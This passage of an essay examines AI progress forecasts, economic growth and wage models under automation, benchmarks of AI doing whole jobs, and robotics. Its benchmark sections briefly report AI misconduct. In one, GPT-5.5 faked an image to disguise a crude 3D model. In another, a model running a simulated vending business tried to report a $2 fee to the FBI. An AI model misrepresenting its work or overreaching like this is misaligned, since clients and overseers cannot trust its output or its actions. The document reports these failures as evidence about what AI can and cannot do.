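Another problem with the full model is that, less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. Keeping only the runs that match corrects the number but doesn't explain why the model was wrong, and Lifland and colleagues say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about the cause. Adding an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May makes the model's date later. I therefore wouldn't put much weight on the difference between February and December.

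The group's dates have also moved several times within a year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward one member's median date for an automated programmer, a much easier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little, and the November update made the large jump to 2027.

### The forecasters' record

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that company leaders had been a little too optimistic, while AI experts had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, made the largest errors. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count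 they had passed that by July. Todd himself had forecast a top score of 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, but models reached 94% in September.

AI researchers made similar mistakes. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* still said AI could match people on months-long research projects "in under a decade" if trends held.

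Forecasters have also expected progress too early. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. By November it judged the speed-up to be five months ahead of the same scenario. AI did improve in between, but such a large swing also suggests that nobody can measure the speed-up well yet. Experts can be decades too early, as I. J. Good was when he guessed that an explosion in science would come in 1978.

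Past underestimates justify earlier dates when forecasters were wrong about the speed of progress. If AI is improving twice as fast as a forecaster assumed, it will cover the remaining distance in half the time. But past underestimates aren't evidence of how long that distance is. Todd's examples concern test scores and revenue, which people can measure within months. Forecasts of when machines will do every job can take decades to check. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrongly predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can within twenty years. A forecaster who has already switched to the faster trend also shouldn't shorten the date again because of the same error. The record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume a return to the slower trends of 2023, but a much weaker reason to favor 2027 specifically.

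### Forecasts of output are a separate matter

All the dates above concern what AI will be able to do. Forecasts of economic growth are usually much more cautious. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists, AI specialists and others what would happen under different rates of AI progress. Economists expected growth of only a few per cent a year even if AI advanced rapidly. Respondents disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable it would become. Korinek and colleagues' scenario of 15% growth by 2030 is at the other extreme, but it is not a forecast.

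Forecasters disagree more about growth than about capabilities partly because a growth forecast also requires assumptions about cost, adoption and the tasks that machines can't do. Suppose two people expect the same benchmark results until 2030 and agree that AI will soon be able to double the economy's output. One thinks firms will take ten years to make full use of it, which would add about 7 percentage points to growth each year, while the other thinks they will take forty years, which would add less than 2.

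The two groups also start from different evidence. AI researchers see models' test scores rise every few months. Economists see that US output per person kept growing at about 2% a year as electricity, cars and computers spread, and they want a strong reason to think AI will be different.

AI companies' revenue measures what customers will pay, but today's figures fit both the view that AI will soon change the economy and more sceptical views. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Revenue of $100 billion a year is about a thousandth of world output. If it tripled every year, it would pass a tenth of today's world output in a little over four years, which is why people who extend trends expect the economy to change soon.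 Economists can reply that such growth rates have always fallen as industries got larger, and that some of the money is diverted from other products.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues from METR's findings that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks he has seen economists make. A shortage could still come later. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

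Generalizing from AI research to the whole economy is an even larger step. Researchers at an AI company work on computers, can test many ideas within days, and have colleagues eager to adopt whatever works. Hospitals and building firms have few of these advantages, so a doubling of progress at Anthropic is weak evidence about how quickly AI would raise their output.

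## What happens to growth and wages if machines can do all work?

In growth models, the outcome differs greatly depending on whether machines can do nearly all work or all of it. If people must still do a few essential tasks, those tasks eventually limit how fast output can grow. If machines can do everything, including building more machines, output can keep growing without more workers or even new ideas. Labour's share of income then falls towards zero, though wages may rise or fall.

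### When a few tasks still need people

Aghion and colleagues, who distinguished the two types of singularity, also built a model in which output depends on many tasks that can't easily replace one another (the elasticity of substitution between them is below one). Suppose 100 workers are split evenly among ten equally important tasks. If machines take over five, the workers can move to the other five, with twenty on each. Automation raises output largely by letting people concentrate on what machines can't do.

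Automation affects capital's share of income in two opposing ways. Machines do more of the tasks, which raises the share. But what they make also becomes cheaper, and people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, which reduces the share. Farming, the standard example, shrank to a small part of the economy as machines transformed it. Spending shifts towards whatever is hardest to improve, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

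In one of their simulations, Aghion and colleagues let machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. With an elasticity of 0.5, taking over 1% of them a year makes output grow by 2% a year. Machines end up doing almost all tasks, yet capital's share of income settles at about a third and workers keep the rest. This balance holds only if automation is the only kind of technical progress. If the machines also get better, growth or capital's share will usually rise over time.

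Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a model of this kind to US data. They estimated how many tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method of measurement they call "heroic". They found that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had never moved beyond the tasks they did in 1950, US businesses would have missed 87% of their later productivity growth. However, if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the 3.6-point gap could be as small as 0.1 points.

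The model also gives a formula for an extreme case, in which machines do some tasks in unlimited quantity and nothing else changes. If those tasks make up a share s of the economy and the elasticity between tasks is σ (sigma), output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2%. Jones and Tonetti also did the calculation for all cognitive labour, which they took to be a third of the economy. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by a factor of 1.5^0.43, or about 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports the same figure from an essay by Charles Jones.

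The 19% gain is low partly because "nothing else changes" means the displaced workers do nothing. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the gain would be about 48% under the same production function.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth in a model where automation speeds up the discovery of ideas and new ideas speed up automation. If machines keep improving as they have in the business sector as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

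In the slower simulation, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or leave 3% to people. It would therefore take decades to tell from ordinary growth statistics which outcome to expect.

The faster simulation is sensitive to details. Growth reaches 13% in the slides Jones presented in May for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) dates that figure to 2040, but expects growth of at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. The assumed pace of automation is the right part of the model to challenge. Workers in the model can move freely to the remaining tasks, so that pace is the main reason growth is slow.

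### How much can one task in twenty hold back?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI researchers' dramatic ones largely to such bottlenecks. How much these bottlenecks limit growth depends on what displaced workers do next.

Suppose people do every task at first, and machines then do 19 of every 20 in unlimited quantity. The table shows how many times larger output can become.

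| Elasticity between tasks | Displaced workers stay idle | Everyone moves to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

With an elasticity of zero, more of one task can't make up for less of another. If machines take over all but one task in twenty and the displaced workers stay idle, output doesn't rise at all, because people do no more of the last task than before. If everyone moves to that task, twenty times as many people do it, and output can grow 20-fold before the economy needs more workers. That much growth takes about 150 years at 2% a year but only 11 years at 30%, so growth could be explosive for a decade despite the bottleneck.

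The 20-fold limit applies only if people keep one in twenty of the tasks they do now. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already did 81% of the tasks in US businesses in 2023, leaving 19% to people. If people end up with 5% of all tasks, they will concentrate on about a quarter of the tasks they do now, and the limit will be about fourfold.

Changing occupations is also hard. The jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect to last for decades include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring an old building and helping a confused dementia patient through the night. An accountant can't become an electrician in a week, and some accountants never will. Over several decades, though, people can retrain, and young people can choose different careers. Bottlenecks are therefore a better reason to expect a slower boom than a small one.

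Once the remaining tasks hold output back, people's work becomes more valuable. In the simulations where machines never take over the last 3% of tasks, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero because machines are plentiful relative to people. Growth falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines could do all cognitive work but no physical work, labour would keep a substantial share of income for as long as physical work stayed essential.

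People have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, and machines that have all of them can do both new and old tasks. This is a reply to the common objection that there will be no "last task" because new technology has always created new work. Trammell and Korinek accept that it has, and warn that counting today's tasks may make full automation look closer than it is.

Coey (2025) argues that cost disease could keep total measured growth low even while AI transformed broad sectors of the economy and greatly raised living standards. Productivity in each sector may therefore be a better guide than total output to how well people will live.

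Estimates for the next decade are lower than most of these results. Jones and Tonetti report that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and calculated 0.7 points a year. After ten years, the economy would be at most 1% larger than otherwise at the first rate and about 7% larger at the second. Neither figure is an estimate of the effect of full automation.

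### When machines can build machines

In an ordinary economy, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose output is K^0.4 × L^0.6, with one unit of labour, so that L is 1. People invest 20% of output in new machines each year, and 5% of the existing machines wear out. Capital then grows at the rate

0.2 × Y/K − 0.05

Without more workers, output per machine (Y/K) falls as machines accumulate. At ten units of capital it is 0.25, so investment is just enough to replace the machines that wear out. Growth then stops unless someone finds a better way to produce things, which is why new ideas are so important in growth theory.

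Now suppose a robot costs one unit of capital and does everything one unit of labour does. Firms can divide their capital between robots, R, and ordinary equipment, E:

Y = E^0.4 × (L + R)^0.6

They get the most output by putting 40% of the total, K + L, into equipment and 60% into workers of either kind. Substituting these amounts gives

Y = 0.4^0.4 × 0.6^0.6 × (K + L) = 0.51 × (K + L)

The exponents on capital (K) and labour (L) have disappeared. When capital is large compared with labour, doubling it nearly doubles output, because equipment and robots double together.

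| Capital | Output without robots | Growth of capital | Output with robots | Growth of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 15% | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0% | 5.6 | 6.2% |
| 100 | 6.3 | −3.7% | 51.5 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | −4.7% | 511 | 5.2% |

With robots, growth settles at 5.2% a year and continues indefinitely, even without new ideas. This growth isn't always explosive. Its rate depends on how much people reinvest and how quickly machines can produce more machines. If the robot economy were three times as productive, growth would settle at about 26% a year. If the machines kept improving, the growth rate itself would rise.

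This can happen even if robots stay expensive. Trammell and Korinek point out that if people can build such machines at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. If a machine that could do any job cost $500,000 a year to run and wages rose by 2% a year from $50,000, employers would switch after about 116 years. Faster progress in AI would make the switch happen sooner, but the long-run result doesn't depend on it.

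Natural resources are a more serious obstacle, since saving can't produce more land. If one essential resource is fixed and nothing can replace it, output must eventually stop growing. But that limit looks distant. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and sunlight delivers more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use.

Trammell and Korinek therefore consider a milder constraint, in which land always receives 5% of income and full automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. Long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. If technical progress is 1% a year, growth rises from 1.5% (1/0.67) to 20% (1/0.05) a year. Because of land, the economy would still stop growing without technical progress, whereas the robots in the table can sustain growth without it.

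### What automated research adds

If machines did all research while production still needed people, faster growth might not last. As with software research, progress keeps accelerating only if the ratio λ/β is above one. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for the whole economy. At that value, automated research would raise long-run growth in output per person from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With a constant population, growth would still fade.

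Averages may mislead here because the ratio is about 5 for computer chips, if chip research hasn't benefited from advances elsewhere, and above 1 for AI software. Hiring more researchers also tends to bring in less able people, a problem that copying the best AI researcher would avoid.

A large temporary boom could happen in any case. With software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The computing power of these chips has been doubling about every ten months. The boom might last long enough for the virtual researchers to work out how to automate everything else.

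Automating production as well makes the feedback much stronger. In Trammell and Korinek's model, growth then becomes hyperbolic no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find, because the growing stock of machines can always supply the extra research effort.

This result assumes that more machines can always speed up research, which may not be true. Some experiments have to follow one another, and some knowledge comes only from making and using things. The need for profit also limits research. A company invests in a better product because it expects to profit until a rival makes a better one. If rivals could do that within weeks, few companies would pay for the research, even if machines could do it easily.

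### Why labour's share can vanish while wages don't

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what people would earn once computers can do every kind of work, controlling robots where the work is physical. In his model, AGI means knowing how to turn computing power, or "compute", into any useful work. Using compute for a particular task still isn't always worthwhile, because compute is limited and has other uses.

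Restrepo divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Output can't keep rising unless people or machines do more bottleneck work or its price rises without limit. Possible examples are producing food and energy, science, deliveries and national defence. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo suggests this includes arts and crafts, hospitality, design, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics.

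As compute grows, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work. This may seem to conflict with comparative advantage, the theory that people and machines should each specialise in what they do relatively best. But any bottleneck work done only by people would stay fixed while the machines' work kept growing, and would hold everything else back. People can still do bottleneck work alongside machines, and they may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

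Output then becomes a simple sum. If Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute that would be needed to replace all its workers, and p is the output from one unit of compute,

Y = p × (Q + H)

This holds exactly if all work is bottleneck work. People doing supplementary work that machines don't do add somewhat less than their replacement cost.

A worker's pay depends on how much compute it would take to replace them in the most computationally demanding work they can do. If replacing them takes 5 units of compute, and each unit produces $10,000 of output a year, the worker earns $50,000. An employer who had to pay more would use compute instead. If the worker left, the employer would have to take 5 units away from other uses, so the work is still worth paying for.

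The table applies this to one million such workers, who together equal 5 million units of compute.

| Compute in machines (units) | Total output | Total wages | Pay per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $100 billion | $50 billion | $50,000 | 50% |
| 45 million | $500 billion | $50 billion | $50,000 | 10% |
| 495 million | $5 trillion | $50 billion | $50,000 | 1% |
| 4,995 million | $50 trillion | $50 billion | $50,000 | 0.1% |

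Output grows 500-fold while pay stays the same, so only workers who also own some of the compute become much richer. Workers can't raise their pay by doing supplementary work, because if portrait painters, for example, earned more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, it would be profitable to automate portraits as well.

The labour share might take a while to collapse. Restrepo estimates that all of today's computers together perform about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain between 10^15 and 10^18. Eight billion brains would therefore have 8,000 to 8 million times the computing power of all existing computers. If compute kept doubling every ten months, as Nvidia's has, it would take about 11 to 19 years to match that. This also assumes that AI software becomes as efficient as the brain.

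The model's most doubtful premise is that enough compute can make up for the absence of a person. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that never gets tired and knows the patient perfectly, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. Most people might not, but some would, and a court might not accept a machine judge, however good. If such work were also essential to growth, human labour would remain scarce and its share of income would not vanish.

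Machines also do science in Restrepo's model, but growth is steady rather than explosive. If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2, output grows by 20% × (1 + 1/2), or 30%. Trammell and Korinek make similar assumptions, but growth keeps accelerating in their model because a richer economy can build machines faster, while Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. An economy in which machines build computers would probably behave more like Trammell and Korinek's, at least until it ran into physical limits.

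### Why wages may rise or crash

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AGI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old wages. The proof is sound if labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. But people in such a zone would also need land, energy and equipment, and would have to outbid machine owners for them.

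Wages could also fall before machines can do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation, which replaces workers, and capital accumulation, which makes workers scarcer relative to capital. In the example below, an economy has one unit of labour and three units of capital. On any task that machines can do, a unit of capital does as much work as a unit of labour. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

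| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 96% |
| 50% | 3 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 75% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 100% | 4 | 1 | 25% |

At first, automation raises wages because people concentrate on the tasks machines can't do. Once more than half of all tasks are automated, there are too many people for the remaining tasks, and the wage starts to fall. By the time 75% are automated, the wage has crashed, even though the other 25% still need people. From then on, some people have to do the same work as machines, for no more than it costs to use a machine.

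More capital can reverse the fall in wages. If machines can do 75% of tasks and capital rises from three units to nine, output doubles to 8 and the wage rises from 1 to 4. But if machines can do 90% of tasks by then, the wage stays at 1.

Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race:

- Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, as in Aghion and colleagues' model. Output and wages both keep rising at about their historical pace.
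- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Growth becomes much faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
- Machines can do everything within five years. Growth is about ten times as fast as in the first version, and wages collapse sooner.
- AI rapidly takes over many tasks, perhaps most cognitive work, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then recover once capital has caught up.

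According to Trammell and Korinek, the early rise in wages is a fairly robust result, but the level wages eventually fall to depends on the choice of production function. Other functions fit the same historical data equally well and imply a different wage after full automation.

The effect on wages depends largely on how completely machines can replace people. When machines are good but imperfect substitutes, adding many more of them makes human work more valuable, as in the earlier example where a hundredfold increase in capital raised the wage 4.6 times. Adding machines that are perfect substitutes has no effect on wages. In the robot economy above, the wage stays at 0.51, whereas ten units of capital without robots would have raised it to 1.5.

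Better robots can reduce wages by drawing investment away from the tools people use. An investor might choose between funding ovens for human bakers and funding robots that build more robots. If robots become more profitable, ovens must earn a higher return to attract money, so bakers get fewer ovens and each baker produces less. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, when capital has a weight of 0.4 in the human sector, doubling the efficiency of robots cuts the wage by 37%. To prevent this, human workers' productivity must grow at least two thirds as fast as the robots' efficiency.

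Scarce land makes the outlook worse. In Trammell and Korinek's model, wages fall towards zero if machines are perfect substitutes for people and all technical progress improves the machines. Well before reaching zero, wages would drop below the cost of food and housing, which both require land. People could then survive only on savings, property, or transfers from others, however rich the economy became. Wages can still rise when land is scarce if machines are less close substitutes for people. If land receives 5% of income, for example, wages keep rising as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20. The elasticity today is at most one, but it would exceed 20 if machines became perfect substitutes.

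Wages can change very differently for different workers, even if the average rises. Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so automating it can make the rest more valuable. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, and they are better paid. A self-driving car, however, does the driver's whole job. In Restrepo's model, the pay of any group of workers can fall suddenly when better software lets machines do the last task that only they could do. If a shortage of compute delays automation instead, the change is gradual and people have time to move to other work.

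People can also choose to keep some jobs for themselves. Korinek and Suh find that if society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, labour can stay scarce enough for wages to keep growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation can also raise wages, but the economy then gives up a growing share of its potential output.

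## What would machines have to do to replace every worker?

To replace every worker, machines would need many separate abilities, which growth models combine into a single assumption of full automation. AI now matches professionals on many well-defined office tasks. There is much less evidence that it can hold a job for months, repair equipment, or handle objects in places that aren't set up for machines.

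### What workers do besides tasks

A bakery's staff bake bread, but they also decide what to bake next and notice when an order makes no sense. They turn up every week for years. A new assistant learns which customers want which loaves. Somebody carries trays through a crowded kitchen, mends the mixer when it jams, sets the prices and argues with the landlord. When a pipe bursts, they improvise. To replace all of them, and everyone they rely on, machines would have to:

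- complete whole jobs, including working out what needs doing and checking the result
- stay reliable for weeks or months
- learn on the job
- handle objects in unplanned settings
- repair machines, including the machines that do the repairs
- run firms
- recover from events nobody foresaw

Growth requires less than replacing every worker. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an economy of mines, factories and power plants could expand very fast even if AI never replaced doctors, lawyers or babysitters. That may be right, but such an economy would still have human workers.

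### Why one gap matters more without people

Suppose an order passes through 50 steps and machines get each step right 99% of the time. About 60% of orders go through without a mistake. A firm can keep a few employees to fix the errors, about one error for every two orders, and still save nearly all its labour. Without those employees, about 40% of its orders would go out with a mistake.

A similar calculation shows how much repair work machines would have to handle. In the robot economy of the previous section, people invested 20% of output, 5% of machines wore out each year, and capital grew by 5.2% a year. Suppose those losses come entirely from breakdowns that other machines can't fix, and every machine breaks down twice a year. If machines can fix 97.5% of breakdowns, about 5% of the stock is lost each year, as before. If they can fix only 90%, the loss is about 20%, and the stock shrinks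 by about 10% a year. The owners could restore growth by investing half of output instead of a fifth, so a gap in repair skills would leave them less to consume but would not necessarily end growth.

Building more machines can't fill some gaps in what machines can do. If machines couldn't restart a power grid after a blackout, for example, the factories that build them would have no electricity. While people are available to work, they can move to the tasks machines can't do, which is why output could grow 20-fold with one task in twenty left to people. That argument doesn't apply to an economy with no human workers.

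### Whole jobs

The best evidence on office work comes from tests that use paid work instead of exam questions. *GDPval* (2025) describes OpenAI's test, which covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year in the United States. Its tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, such as product animations, floor plans and music arrangements. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, half of the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours. Three judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

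Other tests cover different parts of the economy. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes APEX-Agents, which gives models tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, along with files that are mostly irrelevant. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,490 tasks in 55 fields from professionals' past projects. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) focus on fields where they expect AI to earn the most, including chip design and biology.

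| Test | High score | Model or date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 84.9% wins or ties | GPT-5.5 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | 30% | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 21.25% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| GDPx | 12% | November 2026 |

Some of these scores are already out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives the GDPval figure, but OpenAI reported none for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes (2026) notes in an article on that model's ARC-AGI-3 results. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from an OpenAI announcement that Willison (2026) quotes in *GPT-5.6*. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on the same test in November by 5.2 points, at less than a third of the cost.

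A model can do well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index partly because GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, whereas the freelance projects mostly need pictures, video or sound. GDPval's tasks also come with everything the model needs. Brand and Burnham note that none of the three tests they reviewed lets the model ask the client questions or requires it to know a company's policies and strategy. They conclude that even models with perfect scores would change how people do these jobs without eliminating them, since workers would spend more time delegating and checking.

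The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% when the test came out to 15.8% less than a year later, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The latest table from Scale Labs lists Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project in 240.

Failed attempts also cost money. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 of computing per project for Claude Fable 5, which produced acceptable work on 15.8% of projects. If every attempt had reached that limit, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, while the freelancers' projects were worth $633 on average. Actual spending was lower because many attempts stayed under the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to identify the roughly one in six results that were acceptable.

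That checking is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of its crude 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model in the right software. In an economy without workers, machines would need to catch such failures too.

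The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index also complicate forecasts based on METR's time horizon, which assumes that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer. Models did no worse on long projects than on short ones. They could finish some digital art in minutes but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Extending the trend in software tasks is therefore a poor way to predict when all remote work will be automated.

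In a test closer to hiring, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real work from its own organisation. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. One research group's work is a small sample, but Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, so a high score there is evidently not enough to meet that standard.

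### Months of work, and running a shop

Most of these tests end when the model submits a file. An employee has to deal with the consequences the following week, and should do the job better the tenth time. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) links professional assignments so that a model can use what it learned in earlier ones, which makes it a better test of learning on the job than another set of unrelated tasks.

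Running a small business is a good test of reliability because mistakes accumulate. In early 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published *Vending-Bench*, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for months. The better models usually made a profit, but every model failed in some runs. Models lost track of orders or misread delivery dates, and one tried to report a $2 daily fee to the FBI. The failures didn't coincide with a model's working memory filling up, so more memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them. Later models earn far more in such simulations.

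In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also failed to accept a customer's offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 online. In a second phase, newer models and better tools ended most of the losses, but employees could still talk the system into bad deals.

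Binder, who expects AI to transform the economy, wrote in August 2026 that watching Claude run a small store was still like watching a child with a lemonade stand. Even a consistently profitable office shop would be a modest achievement, since it has free premises and friendly customers. A firm also has to borrow, choose what business to be in, and survive competitors trying to put it out of business. The people who ran these trials could step in at any time, so the trials can't show what happens without human intervention.

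### Could an office worker's AI drive a robot?

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also do physical work. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. Machines with the necessary strength and precision have existed for decades. People began handling radioactive material with remote-controlled arms in the late 1940s, and have since performed surgery and built underwater structures by remote control. Binder reasons that if a machine can do skilled work when a competent person controls it, the missing part is the control, which AI could supply.

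The usual reply is Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that evolution has been refining perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so the skills people find effortless may be the most complicated ones. Knowing what a slipping cup looks like is enough to animate one, but a robot holding the cup has to feel the slip and tighten its grip in a fraction of a second.

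Remote-controlled arms are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. They show that the hardware can do the job, but a human brain still controls the movement, and Moravec thought that ability would be hard to copy.

Much of the disagreement depends on which jobs count as remote. A person can already operate an excavator from an office. If that counts as remote work, an AI that can do every remote job can by definition operate machinery, but it is much harder to build than one that automates accountancy and programming. If it doesn't count, an AI could do every remote job and still be unable to thread a cable through a wall.

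Language models are getting better at planning physical tasks. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75 on an early test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm is already adding harder tasks. Binder also points out that the methods behind language models work for handling objects, and that robots trained on recordings of people can now fold laundry and assemble boxes. This weakens Moravec's paradox as a prediction, though it doesn't show that robots can do this work all year.

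#### Demonstrations and shifts

A video of a robot folding one shirt shows that the task is possible, but an employer also needs to know how many shirts the robot can fold before somebody has to help. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours. These runs are much more informative than a short video, but they are still shorter than a working week.

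Figure, which makes humanoid robots, reported a longer trial the same month. Over eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding and worked about 1,250 hours, or about 31 forty-hour weeks. The robots did real production work, but they repeated the same few movements at a workstation that engineers had prepared.

Homes are harder, because every kitchen is different and people leave things on the floor. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO home robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators remotely guide the robot through chores it couldn't do on its own. This can be useful to customers and provides training data, but people still do some of the work from elsewhere.

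Driverless taxis are probably the best example of machines doing sustained physical work in an uncontrolled setting. Waymo has carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020. However, its cars don't have to handle objects, and people still clean and repair them.

### Repair and surprises

Evidence on automated repair is thinner. In Figure's trial, the part that failed most often was the robot's forearm, where motors and cables are packed into a small space. People diagnosed the problem and redesigned the forearm. Repair is harder to automate than assembly because breakdowns vary. A bolt may have rusted, the previous technician may have used the wrong part, or the fault may appear only when the machine is hot.

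Repair machines also break down, but two robots that can repair each other avoid the need for an endless series of repair machines, as long as they have spare parts and don't both fail at the same time.

Thousands of machines running the same software are particularly at risk of failing at the same time. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, cars stopped in the road, and Waymo suspended the service. Human drivers also cope badly with dead traffic lights, but they don't rely on a shared remote team to confirm what to do.

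Waymo could change its software afterwards because its engineers understood what had gone wrong. An economy without workers would need machines that could work out what went wrong and fix it themselves, including after events that had never appeared in their training or tests. A benchmark can't easily measure this ability, because somebody has to think of an event to test for it.

### One motor, from ore to installation

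A robot's electric motor contains copper wire, thin sheets of steel and, usually, magnets made with the metal neodymium. Machines do most of the heavy work of producing the motor, but people still work at every stage.

| Stage | What machines do | Where people still work |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Drill, dig and crush rock; driverless trucks haul ore at some large mines | Surveying, blasting, repairing trucks and crushers |
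| Refining | Pump, heat and separate materials around the clock | Clearing blockages, relining furnaces, handling leaks |
| Making wire, steel sheets and magnets | Draw, stamp, press and bake | Changing tools, finding the cause of bad batches |
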